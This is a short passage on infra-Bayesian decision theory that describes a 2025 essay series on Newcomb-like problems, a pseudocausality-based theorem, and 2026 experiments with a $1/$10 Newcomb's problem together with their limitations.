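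Later work has made these claims more precise. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of essays that began appearing in 2025, covers repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR Blackmail and counterfactual mugging. One essay, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, states a theorem that gives a sufficient condition, based on pseudocausality, for an infra-Bayesian agent to come close to the optimal decision.

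The 2026 experiments included Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The infra-Bayesian agent switched between taking one box and taking two at the correct predictor accuracy, 0.55, but it knew the prizes and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The reported bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.
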